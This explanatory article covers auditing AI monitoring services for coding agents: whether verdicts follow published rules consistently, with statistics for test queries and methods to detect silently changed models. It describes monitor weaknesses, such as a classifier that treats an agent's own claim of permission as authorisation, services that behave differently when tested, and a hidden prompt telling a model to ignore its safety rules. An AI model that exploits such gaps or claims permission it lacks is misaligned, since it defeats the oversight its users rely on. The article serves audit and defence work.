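# Auditing an AI monitoring service: checking that it applies its stated rules consistently to every customer

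## What a monitoring service promises and what there is to check

An AI monitoring service runs a classifier over its customers' AI traffic and reports breaches of stated rules. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here "flagged" and "not flagged". In 2026 it is often a large language model working from written instructions. The traffic consists of the inputs that people and programs give a customer's AI systems, the systems' outputs, and the actions they take, such as running commands, sending files and making payments. The service publishes the rule, and each customer receives verdicts on its own traffic. The customer usually cannot see how the service gets from the rule to a verdict, or see any other customer's traffic. In an audit, an independent party tries to find out whether the verdicts follow from the published rule, for each customer and from one month to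 the next.

### From transcript to alert

Apollo Research's *Watcher* is a service of this kind for coding agents, AI systems that write and run code for developers. When an agent proposes an action, such as running a command or sending a file, Watcher intercepts it and first compares it with a list of fixed patterns. In the newer version, described in Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, these patterns settle 55% of actions immediately. A cheap language model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger, more expensive model, which scores the action's severity from 1 to 10. If the score reaches a threshold, 6 by default, Watcher blocks the action or asks the developer to decide. Other monitors periodically review the whole session. When they find something serious enough, an alert goes to the customer's Slack channel with a link to the transcript, and someone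 on the security team reviews it.

Most of this pipeline relies on judgement. Apollo Research explains that a command that installs a software package may be what the task needs or may download malicious code, and only the context settles which. The stronger model therefore receives much of the transcript, the cheap model's assessment and a history of recent human decisions in the same session. This means an auditor can't assume that the same command in two sessions should get the same verdict. The company also counts it as an advantage that Watcher improves whenever the underlying models do, but this means verdicts can change even when the wording of a rule doesn't.

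In the other common arrangement, the company that hosts the AI model watches the customers who use it. Microsoft does this for models in its Azure cloud. Algorithms look for signs of abuse, the system may then draw a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's replies, and language models review the sample. Where necessary, Microsoft employees review it further and confirm or correct the classification under predefined guidelines. Here the customer did not choose the rule, and it can lose access for severe or repeated breaches. Because of the sampling, Microsoft may review one customer but not another who behaves identically.

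### Four claims

A service of either kind makes four claims, openly or by implication:

- Consistency: like cases get like verdicts under the same version of the rule.
- Notice: the rule has not changed without a version and a date.
- Equality: all customers are under the same rule, apart from settings that the service has disclosed.
- Sound judgment: the verdicts are right under a fair reading of the rule and the facts.

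Consistency, notice and equality together come close to what *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls procedural regularity, which means that every decision falls under an announced rule, consistently applied. Kroll and colleagues had visa lotteries, tax audits and credit decisions in mind, and they break the property into parts that an outsider could verify. The same policy must have produced each decision, and the decision-maker must have fixed and recorded that policy before knowing whom it would affect. Anyone with the policy and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision. No interested party may control any randomness in the process, because an operator could then redraw until it got the result it wanted.

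Two of these parts are hard to apply to a monitoring service. Its customers are long-standing subscribers, so it knows whom an amendment will affect, and an auditor can ask only that it record the amendment before the traffic arrives. Decisions made by a language model are also harder to reproduce, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs.

Procedural regularity does not cover whether a judgment is sound. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying a practice consistently does not guarantee that it is good policy or rests on sound reasoning. But they argue that consistency comes first, because it is fruitless to test a rule for anything else until one knows which rule produced the decision.

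### An invented service with three faults

The following service and its figures are invented. It has three customers, A, B and C, and one published rule, "flag any agent that sends data outside the customer's systems without authorisation". A language model scores each agent session from 1 to 10, the service flags scores of 6 and above, a human reviewer looks at the flags, and the customer gets an alert. According to the settings page, A, B and C have identical settings.

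The service has three faults. It flags B's sessions only if they score 8 or higher, and has told nobody. In March its staff rewrote the instruction behind the published rule, also without telling anyone. Before the change, the classifier counted every cloud-storage address as outside the customer's systems, but since then it has ignored the addresses of the large storage providers. The classifier also misreads one kind of case for all three customers. If an agent writes in the transcript that it has permission to send a file, the classifier treats that statement as authorisation, even if nobody gave permission.

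Each of the four claims can hold while another fails. The table shows each fault separately, in a case where as many of the other claims as possible still hold. It also includes a case where the only problem is an inconsistent classifier.

| Situation | Consistency | Notice | Equality | Sound judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's threshold has been 8 from the start, in a week when every score is either 5 or lower, or 8 or higher | holds | holds | fails | holds |
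| The March rewrite, in a month when all cloud uploads go to customers' own accounts | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| The classifier accepts any agent's own statement as permission | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| The same upload scores 5 on one run and 7 on the next, whoever the customer is | fails | holds | holds | fails on one run |

During B's week of clear-cut scores, all three customers got the right verdicts, so comparing those verdicts would not have revealed that B was under a different rule the whole time. The problem with the rewrite is also easy to miss. A, which keeps its files with a large storage provider, will notice only that some false alarms have stopped. But C will get no alert if one of its agents uploads a customer list to a stranger's account with the same provider.

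### Settings are not differential treatment

B's threshold of 8 would be acceptable if B had asked for it and the settings page showed it. Differential treatment means different verdicts or consequences for customers whose cases and disclosed settings are the same. Apollo Research lets customers change thresholds, add rules, edit the instructions to the grading models and choose the models themselves. Microsoft lets certain customers apply for modified abuse monitoring, which turns off human review and the storage of prompts for it, though automated review may continue. Under these published terms, two Azure customers can send the same prompts and receive different scrutiny. A customer with the exemption can check an attribute in the Azure portal to confirm that storage for review is off, but the value comes from Microsoft's own system.

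To interpret a difference in verdicts, an auditor needs the dated settings of every customer in the comparison. Watcher's settings come in layers: Apollo's defaults at the bottom, then the choices of the customer's administrators, then those of individual users. Apollo can update a default, which changes verdicts for customers who kept it but not for those who had overridden it. Two customers can therefore start to get different verdicts without anyone having singled out either. Whether that breaches the notice claim depends on whether the service announced the update. Microsoft's documentation includes a dated change log, which lists the introduction of AI review of prompts and completions under 18 November 2024. That entry gives customers some notice, but it would not tell them which verdicts had changed.

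A service can also apply a rule evenly and still flag one customer more often than another. Suppose C is a freight company whose agents write to outside carriers all day. A rule about sending data outside will produce far more flags for C than for A, even if the service applies it the same way to both. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, made a related argument against Kroll and colleagues. She argued that biased outcomes are often caused by broader social processes and not by the code, so technical tools cannot prevent them by themselves. Her subject is discrimination between people, where the stakes are much higher, but the reasoning also applies here. Proof that C was under the same rule as A would not show whether the rule suits C's business.

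### What the auditor has to work with

How much of this an auditor can check depends on what the service hands over. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations of AI incidents by what the investigator can access. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access covers the logs, the prompts in force and the configuration. White-box access covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead puts logs, source code and documentation in a class called "outside-the-box", separate from access to the model. For a monitoring service, it is simplest to ask whether the auditor has only the verdicts, has the logs as well, or also has the model and its instructions.

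*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers often rely on black-box access, while internal teams may see everything. Developers still decide what access third parties get to frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Even a fully cooperative service may have less to show an auditor than expected. Watcher's default configuration uses GPT-5.6 Luna for the first screening and Claude Opus 4.7 for the final call, and both models belong to other companies. Apollo can show an auditor its instructions, thresholds and logs, but not the models' weights. If a supplier changes a model without saying so, verdicts may shift unexpectedly for both the monitoring service and its customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify such silent updates as an obstacle to reproducing any finding made from outside. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are ordinary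 files, which whoever runs the system can rewrite to show events that never took place. It therefore matters that Apollo stores the sessions when it hosts the service, while customers who host Watcher themselves keep their own.

How much an auditor can learn from verdicts alone depends on the question. For *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained well over a thousand small classifiers for each of two tasks, then trained automated auditors to examine them. In the first task, the auditor estimated how far apart a classifier's average predictions were for two groups, which is roughly the question B's threshold raises. More queries made the estimate more accurate, while access to the model's internals improved it only slightly. In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor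 who saw only the yes-or-no predictions could detect these answers no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to the raw scores and internal layers helped. These were toy models with five input features and synthetic data, so the error rates will not carry over to a language model that grades agent sessions. But an auditor of such a model would probably face the same problem, because a bare "not flagged" doesn't show which transcript produced it, unless the auditor already knows how the classifier would have answered.

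### Counting errors

An auditor who has only the service's verdicts must work by counting them, which requires four terms. A false positive is a flag on conduct that the rule allows. A false negative is a breach that the service fails to flag. Recall is the share of real breaches that the service flags, and precision is the share of flags that mark real breaches.

A service can have high recall but poor precision when breaches are rare. Suppose A's agents take 10,000 actions in a month and 10 of them are breaches. The service flags 9 of the 10, a recall of 90%, and also flags 15 harmless actions. Its precision is then 9 out of 24, or about 38%, even though it wrongly flagged fewer than two in every thousand harmless actions.

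Apollo Research reports 92.9% recall on high-severity actions, those that deserve a score of 8 to 10, and no blocks on benign ones, which deserve 1 to 3. The company ran this test itself, on a set of 1,965 actions into which it had injected failures. By a standard rule of thumb, no errors in *n* independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. Even if all 1,965 actions had been benign, the true rate of false alarms could therefore be as high as about 15 in 10,000. The two figures also leave out actions that deserve a score of 4 to 7, where a threshold of 6 and a threshold of 8 can give different verdicts.

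Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size if the difference exists. In a paired test, the auditor sends the same items through the accounts of A and B and compares the verdicts one by one. If one item in twenty scores 6 or 7, then 20 items give a 64% chance of at least one mismatch, and 60 items give 95%. Finding no mismatch in 20 items is therefore weak evidence that the accounts are treated alike. These figures assume that the same item always gets the same score. If the classifier's scores vary, a single mismatch doesn't prove that the accounts are treated differently, and the auditor must also send items through A's account twice to learn how often verdicts differ by chance.

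### Fingerprints and signatures

If the service prepared them in advance, hashes and digital signatures can provide more direct evidence about the March rewrite than counting can. A hash is a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document.

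Suppose the invented service had published a signed and dated hash of its instruction in January. An auditor who received the current instruction in April could hash it, see that the two hashes differ, and conclude that the text had changed. The signature would keep the service from denying that it published the January hash. Kroll and colleagues build their own protocol partly on a related technique, the cryptographic commitment.

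A matching hash would prove less than a mismatch, because it would show that the auditor has the January file but not that the classifier was using it when it judged B's traffic. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes special hardware to solve the same problem, that monitored parties have no technical means to verify that the actual scope of monitoring matches the stated one. No hash or signature would expose the misreading either. If the January instruction already told the classifier to accept an agent's statement as permission, the hashes would match even though the verdicts were wrong.

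## What test queries can and cannot prove

An auditor who sees only verdicts can still test the service by sending it items, or asking a customer to send them, and comparing each verdict with the one that the stated rule and the customer's disclosed settings require. A verdict that differs from the required one is called a deviation. The arithmetic of these tests is simple, but it holds only if the service treats the auditor's items like any others.

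### The chance of catching a deviation

Suppose the service deviates on a share *f* of all items, and the auditor draws *n* items independently and at random from the same traffic. Each item has a 1 − *f* chance of showing no deviation. The chance that all *n* items show no deviation is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Random tests | Deviation on 1 item in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
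|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate when all 300 tests come back clean. Setting (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives an *f* of 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, all 300 tests would come back clean less than one time in twenty, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The 3/*n* rule of thumb approximates this calculation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% means that the method will give a wrong bound in at most one audit in twenty. It is not the probability that this service's rate is under 1%.

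A bound of 1% can be nearly worthless when breaches are rare. In the earlier example, 10 of A's 10,000 actions were breaches. A classifier that never flagged anything would deviate on only those 10, or one action in 1,000, and would pass a random test of 300 items about three times in four. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of its failures, the auditor needs about 3,000 random tests (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994), and someone has to work out the right verdict for each.

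Estimating a rate usually takes even more items. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how an auditor can measure the gap between two groups in the share of positive decisions. According to the paper, random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries to keep the error to at most ε. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the bound behind that figure, an auditor needs about 18,400 items per customer to estimate each flag rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

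Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, treat a black-box audit as a hypothesis test and show that the starting presumption determines who has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, that presumption stands after 20 clean tests, but it would also stand if no tests were run. If the auditor instead presumes that the service deviates on at least 1% of items, the service needs 299 clean tests in a row to clear itself at the 5% level, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

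Cen and Alur also warn that repeating an audit makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each audit, because a language model's verdicts vary from run to run and the auditor's own answer key may contain mistakes. If the auditor repeats the audit every month on fresh items, it has a 46% chance of wrongly accusing an honest service at least once in a year.

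### Aiming the tests

Random sampling is an inefficient way to look for a fault the auditor already suspects. B's secret threshold of 8 changes the verdict only for sessions that score 6 or 7. If such sessions make up one in 1,000 of B's traffic, a random test needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of catching the threshold. But if the auditor can write sessions that each have an even chance of scoring 6 or 7, five of them give a 97% chance.

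Targeted test queries help find a fault only if the auditor has guessed correctly where it lies. Testing five borderline sessions would probably reveal nothing about the March rewrite, which affects uploads to large storage providers. If the service judges all five correctly, the auditor learns something about borderline sessions but very little about the rest of B's traffic.

Stronger assumptions about the classifier allow an auditor to save more queries. Yan and Zhang consider a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and returns yes when the total passes a cut-off. An auditor can find the boundary of such a classifier by binary search, starting with one item on each side, querying the point halfway between them, and repeatedly halving the interval. For two groups with normally distributed features, the number of queries then grows roughly with the number of features, which is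 better than 1/ε² when there are few features and the auditor needs high precision. But an agent transcript has no short list of features, and two transcripts have no obvious halfway point. To aim tests at a language-model classifier, the auditor has to rely on knowledge of the rule and its likely misreadings.

### If the service can recognise the test

A company that runs a monitoring service decides which model, instruction and threshold to apply to each item, so it could treat test queries differently from customers' items. Cen and Alur argue that AI suits black-box auditing better than human decision-making does, because people can behave differently when they know that someone is watching, whereas the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to be faithful to how it would behave in practice. That guarantee holds for a fixed model, but not necessarily for a monitoring service.

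If the service can tell the auditor's items from ordinary traffic, it can apply the stated rule to those items and a different rule to everything else. The auditor will then see the same correct verdicts whether the service deviates on none of the ordinary items or all of them, so agreement on the test items is no evidence about the rest. In the formula, *f* is the deviation rate among the items the auditor sends. That rate is zero here, so sending more tests won't reveal deviations elsewhere.

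If the service can recognise test queries, its correct verdicts on them are weaker evidence of how it treats customers, but it still has to explain any wrong ones. This problem can arise without bad intent. For example, a service that handles test accounts on a separate, better maintained system may also behave differently when tested.

The service may recognise only some of the test items. If it recognises a share *r* of them and follows its rules on those, and if recognition doesn't depend on whether it would otherwise deviate, the deviation rate in the tests falls from *f* to *f*(1 − *r*). If it recognises nine in ten, the auditor needs 3,000 clean tests to support the bound that 300 would otherwise support. The auditor won't know *r*, so an honest report of a clean result states the bound together with the assumption that the service could not recognise the tests.

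Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. In their example, which is close to the case of a monitoring service, a social media platform could run a more lenient moderation model during an audit and return to the stricter one afterwards. They also point to criticism of a joint study by Meta and independent scientists, in which Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. Such a difference undermines what the researchers can conclude about ordinary operation, though it doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead them.

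The auditor has to make its test queries blend in. They should resemble the customer's real sessions in content, length and timing, and arrive unannounced through accounts with an ordinary history. The auditor shouldn't take them from a published test set or reuse them after the service has learned which queries were tests.

If a customer keeps its own copy of its sessions and alerts, the auditor can draw a random sample from them after the service has given its verdicts. The service cannot single out these sessions because nobody has chosen them when it judges them. It could still treat the customer's whole account with special care if it knew that the customer lets auditors in, so the auditor should also choose the customers late. The sample will contain few real breaches, and the auditor must judge every session in it from scratch.

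### Theorems about companies that try to pass

Since 2022 several papers have examined what an auditor can guarantee when a company is actively trying to pass. They deal with fairness between two groups of people, but the same mathematics applies if the groups are the sessions of customers A and B and a positive decision is a flag. Most of them model a different trick from recognition, in which the company answers the audit queries honestly, then switches to another classifier that gives the same answers on the audited items but can give any answers elsewhere.

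Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate whichever classifier the company switches to. They assume the auditor knows which family of classifiers the company must choose from. Random sampling can give an accurate estimate on the day of the audit and still fail this standard badly. Suppose B has 10,000 possible sessions, A's verdicts are fixed, and the company's family of classifiers can give any combination of answers on B's sessions. A handful of random queries is enough to estimate B's flag rate to within 25 percentage points. After checking 5,000 sessions, the auditor will know the rate very precisely, but the company can still change its answers on the other 5,000 and move the rate by up to 50 points. Yan and Zhang find an optimal strategy for choosing manipulation-proof queries, but they prove that even approximating the number of queries it needs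 is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They also offer a more practical algorithm that comes reasonably close to the optimum.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a company's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing queries does better than random sampling. The auditor cannot infer the answer on one item from the answer on another, so only the share of each group's items checked matters. Before the audit, the gap in flag rates between the groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The audit reduces the width of that range from 2 to 2 minus the sum of the two shares. Checking 10% of group A's sessions and 10% of group B's, for example, narrows it to 1.8.

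Godinot and colleagues also tried less extreme cases, including a toy classifier that memorises some answers and outputs no for everything else. When it could memorise answers for 500 of 1,000 possible inputs, even the best choice of 300 audit items barely brought the range down to 1. They then tested about 500 configurations of four common types of model on three datasets, and found that more flexible models could change more after an audit.

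A large language model is much more flexible than any of these. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of system the service runs also faces the worst case by default, as Godinot and colleagues point out, because the auditor can't rule out any pattern of answers. The theorem even overstates what an auditor of a monitoring service can learn, because it assumes a fixed set of inputs. Agent sessions rarely repeat exactly, so an audit in March covers almost none of April's traffic.

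Aimed tests are still useful because they raise the chance of finding a fault that exists now. But the theorem rules out any choice of items for which correct answers would restrict the service's behaviour everywhere else.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can still widen the gap between two groups' flag rates after an audit. It can always widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*, where *N* is the number of items whose verdicts the company would want to change, *B* is the number the auditor can check, and *s* is the size of the larger group. Say customers A and B have 1,000 sessions each, with 50 flagged for each. To open the largest possible gap in B's favour, the service would flag A's other 950 sessions and drop B's 50 flags, so *N* is 1,000. After the best possible audit of 300 sessions, it can still open a gap of 70 percentage points.

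That is not a plausible threat if taken literally, because A would notice hundreds of false alarms. But B would be unlikely to notice 50 missing alerts. Customers guard against excessive flagging, so the auditor can concentrate on sessions that the service should flag. In experiments on three standard datasets, Verma and colleagues found that audit sets of items near the classifier's decision boundary left less room for manipulation than random sets. The companies in those experiments had to choose from limited families of classifiers, so their answers near the boundary constrained their answers elsewhere.

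Garcia Bourrée and colleagues model a platform that receives all the audit queries at once, recognises them, and alters its answers to look fair. The auditor's defence is prior knowledge of what believable answers look like. They first prove that this knowledge is useless if the platform shares it, since the platform can then pick answers that are both fair and believable. They therefore give the auditor a private set of items with known right answers, and let it call the platform dishonest if too many answers are wrong.

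Whether this works depends on how much the right answers differ between groups. If a perfectly accurate lender would approve one group more often than the other, a lender who wants to look even-handed has to give some wrong answers, which the auditor can count. If the right answers show no gap, the chance of detection in the model is zero.

An auditor can place seeded cases, which are test items with a known right answer, among a monitoring service's ordinary traffic. A service that recognises these cases can apply its published rule to them and look both compliant and accurate, even if it treats other traffic differently. Keeping the answer key secret won't expose such a service, because the right answer is usually the verdict that follows from the published rule. Secrecy still helps because it makes the cases harder to recognise.

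Garcia Bourrée and colleagues ran experiments on census records and celebrity photographs, using between 100 and 5,000 audit queries. Platforms could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. In one task, deciding whether a person was smiling, the gap a platform could hide shrank to zero as the auditor added queries. In the other tasks, platforms could still hide some of the gap however many queries the auditor sent. Smiling was the easiest task, so the auditor could treat even a few wrong answers as suspicious. Borderline agent sessions, where the result depends on B's threshold, are more like the hard tasks.

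### What more access changes

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends that every auditor get at least black-box access. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to ask for more access. Goyal and colleagues varied access, queries and computing power together, and measured what each further level of access adds.

In the test with swapped answers, the developer chose a substitute input as similar as possible to the real one but with the opposite verdict. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, bare verdicts gave 0.5. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first layer, the one closest to the input, raised it by another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model added little.

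A third experiment used models closer in size to those a monitoring service would use. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to tell when four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lying. On average, detectors trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer scored slightly higher (0.92) than detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts with no internal access (0.90). With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the detectors were tested on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. An auditor should therefore not expect a detector for one kind of cheating to catch another.

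If the auditor could see scores as well as verdicts, a single session with a score of 7 and no flag would expose the fault in B's threshold, provided the service reported the score truthfully.

Internal layers are less useful for catching a service that recognises test queries. In the experiment, the developer reported an answer that didn't belong to the query, and the internal layers showed the mismatch. But a service that recognises a test query can run the stated rule on it, so every score and internal layer will be genuine. The auditor will then learn how the service handles test queries, which may differ from how it handles customers' queries.

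Access to verdicts on ordinary traffic does help. If the auditor can draw its own sample from the service's logs and check it against customers' copies, the formula applies again, because the service gave those verdicts before anyone had chosen which ones to check. With a copy of the model and its instructions, the auditor could run as many tests as it liked without the service seeing them, but it would still need evidence that the same version judges customers' traffic.

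Auditors often have to negotiate for access. When METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could not query the main model involved. An auditor of a monitoring service who can get only one kind of access should probably ask to sample past verdicts at random rather than for access to the model.

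## Laboratory tests for inconsistent verdicts and changed classifiers

An auditor who suspects an unannounced change to the classifier can send the same sessions through the service on two dates and compare the verdicts. To interpret any differences, the auditor needs to know how often an unchanged classifier gives different verdicts on the same session. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured this kind of inconsistency, mostly by having language models judge which of two answers to a question was better. That task has more close calls than a monitoring service's traffic, so the rates below are probably higher than a monitoring service's would be.

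### The same item, judged again

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two answers to each of 500 prompts, three times in one day. Yorke fixed the model's version and set its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each next word, to zero. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable word, so the three runs should have matched. But from one run to another, the outcome (a win for either answer, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between two of the runs, the outcome shifted towards one answer on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49.

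When Yorke told the judge to give its verdict without reasoning first, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun. The new instructions also dropped several other steps, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the reasoning made the outcomes more consistent. The judge also called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%.

The rate varies widely between models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on one cloud platform, again with fixed versions and zero temperature. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of items, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5.2%. For Sonnet's next version, 4.6, the rate was 3.6%, so an auditor has to measure it again after an upgrade. Gemini's disagreement came from roughly one item in eight, and on those items two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

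Higher temperatures make verdicts less stable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature one.

Ayyagari did not isolate the causes but pointed to known features of cloud computing. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch can affect the order of the additions. Some models use only a subset of their parts for each request, and the other requests in the batch can also affect which parts are used. Different hardware is another possible cause. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab traced run-to-run differences to batch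 sizes that vary with server load. A monitoring service that rents its models can't control any of these causes.

Repeating a test and taking the majority verdict reduces noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each of 29 tasks to two OpenAI models 50 times. On average, it took 11 trials for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure for a service that flags a session on 72% of runs. Two runs disagree about 40% of the time, but the majority of 11 runs is "flagged" about 94% of the time.

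Repeating identical sessions can hide inconsistency, because a service that stores its first verdict and returns it each time will look perfectly consistent. Ayyagari did not prevent such reuse, so the true rates of inconsistency in that experiment may be higher than the measured ones. Identical sessions also make the test easy to recognise.

### The same item, reworded

Rewording the session would avoid both problems, but rewording can itself change the verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models, which are classifiers that label a language model's replies safe or unsafe. Another language model reworded each reply several times and discarded versions that changed the meaning. The table shows how often at least one rewording reversed the label, with the lowest and highest figures among the six models.

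| Guard model's view of the original reply | Replies with at least one reversed label |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Ambiguous | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% |

In one example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 out of 1 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41.

A single rewording would reverse fewer labels than the table suggests, because each reply was reworded several times and so had several chances to change label. The language model that checked the rewordings also makes mistakes, so some rewordings may have changed the meaning. The bottom row probably covers few replies, since its percentages are figures such as 50, 60 and 75. Even so, these results are the closest to a monitoring service's work, and the bottom row is worrying because a breach that the classifier is sure about in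 one wording may pass in another.

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to give reworded replies similar scores, which cut the average flip rate by between 45% and 81%. A monitoring service could do the same to become more consistent, but it would have to announce the retraining.

### Noise comes before any accusation

Suppose an auditor runs the same 500 sessions through a service in February and April, and 100 verdicts differ. If the classifier is as inconsistent as Yorke's judge, about 106 would differ even if nothing had changed. If it is as stable as Claude Haiku 4.5 was, the auditor should expect fewer than one to differ. The 100 differences could therefore be noise or overwhelming evidence of a change. None of these experiments used the models that Watcher runs on, so the auditor has to measure how often the service's own verdicts differ when nothing has changed.

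An auditor can easily copy Yorke's method for separating inconsistent verdicts from a changed classifier. The auditor runs each version of the judge at least twice and measures how often it disagrees with itself, then measures how often the two versions disagree with each other. Subtracting the average of the two self-disagreement rates from the disagreement between versions gives what Yorke calls the excess. If each item has the same chance of each verdict under both versions, the excess is zero on average.

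In one comparison, Yorke rewrote the judge's criteria to put accuracy first. Outcomes under the original and rewritten criteria differed on 26.9% of prompts. Repeat runs with the same criteria also differed, on 21.2% of prompts for the original and 19.3% for the rewritten version, so the difference between the two versions was 6.7 percentage points above the average of those rates. The overall score moved by half a point, which is too little to distinguish from zero. A customer who watches only the number of alerts per month could miss this kind of change.

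An auditor who rewords sessions can use the same method, but has to measure the noise with pairs of rewordings sent in the same month. Otherwise the effect of the wording will look like a change in the classifier.

### Model Equality Testing

Researchers have also built direct tests of whether the model behind a service has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examines whether companies that rent out access to open models are running the models they advertise. A company might, for example, save money by quantising a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely.

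The test needs a reference, which can be text from the published model weights or text that the same service produced earlier. In the main experiments, the auditor took 25 prompts and collected an average of 10 completions for each, from both the reference and the service. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Compare pairs of completions of the same prompt position by position, and count the positions that match.
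2. Average these counts for pairs within the reference sample, for pairs within the service's sample, and for pairs with one completion from each.
3. Add the two within-sample averages and subtract twice the mixed average. The result estimates a distance known as the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when both samples come from the same model.
4. Shuffle the completions between the two samples many times and recompute the result, to see how large it gets by chance.

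With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models that watermark their text with hidden statistical patterns. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit from 16-bit numerical precision. It detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time, even after a single pass through the examples. It caught nearly all complete swaps of one model for another, but only about three-quarters of those between closely related Llama models.

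In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven deviated from the weights that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results are now out of date because companies have replaced both the models and the software that ran them. A deviation didn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a coding task, the measured distance was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy.

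### The rank-based uniformity test

A dishonest company could notice that someone is sending the same prompt ten times and switch back to the advertised model. To avoid detection, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt only once and uses prompts from real conversations.

The auditor needs its own working copy of the advertised model. It sends 100 different prompts to the service, collects one response to each, and generates 100 responses to each prompt with its own copy. It then scores each response by how unlikely its words are under the copy. To compute the score, the auditor finds each word's rank in the copy's list of likely next words, takes the logarithm of each rank, and averages the logarithms over the response.

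Next, the auditor ranks the service's response among the 100 reference responses to the same prompt, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the advertised model, its response is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread. To compute it, the auditor puts the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, sorts them, and compares each with the position it would have if they were evenly spaced. The statistic is the sum of the squared gaps plus a small constant. A large value means the models probably differ.

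Zhu and colleagues varied the share of queries that went to a substitute model from none to all, and averaged the power of their rank-based test over that range. For models quantised to 4 bits, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for Gao and colleagues' test with the same 100 queries. Both tests mostly failed on 8-bit versions, where the rank-based test averaged between 0.05 and 0.13. The rank-based test detected hidden instructions more easily, averaging between 0.86 and 0.90 when the company secretly added a prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The March rewrite also changed the instructions while keeping the same model, but the change was much subtler.

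The two tests gave different results for one endpoint that served the Mistral model. The position-by-position test reported a difference in every trial, but the rank-based test did so in only 19%. The endpoint was leaving out a space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the position-by-position test reported a difference in 21% of trials.

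The rank-based test doesn't suit a service like Watcher, because outsiders can't run their own copies of the closed models it uses. For the same reason, they can't recompute the responses directly, as the DiFR method does. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tried their test against a company that knows how it works.
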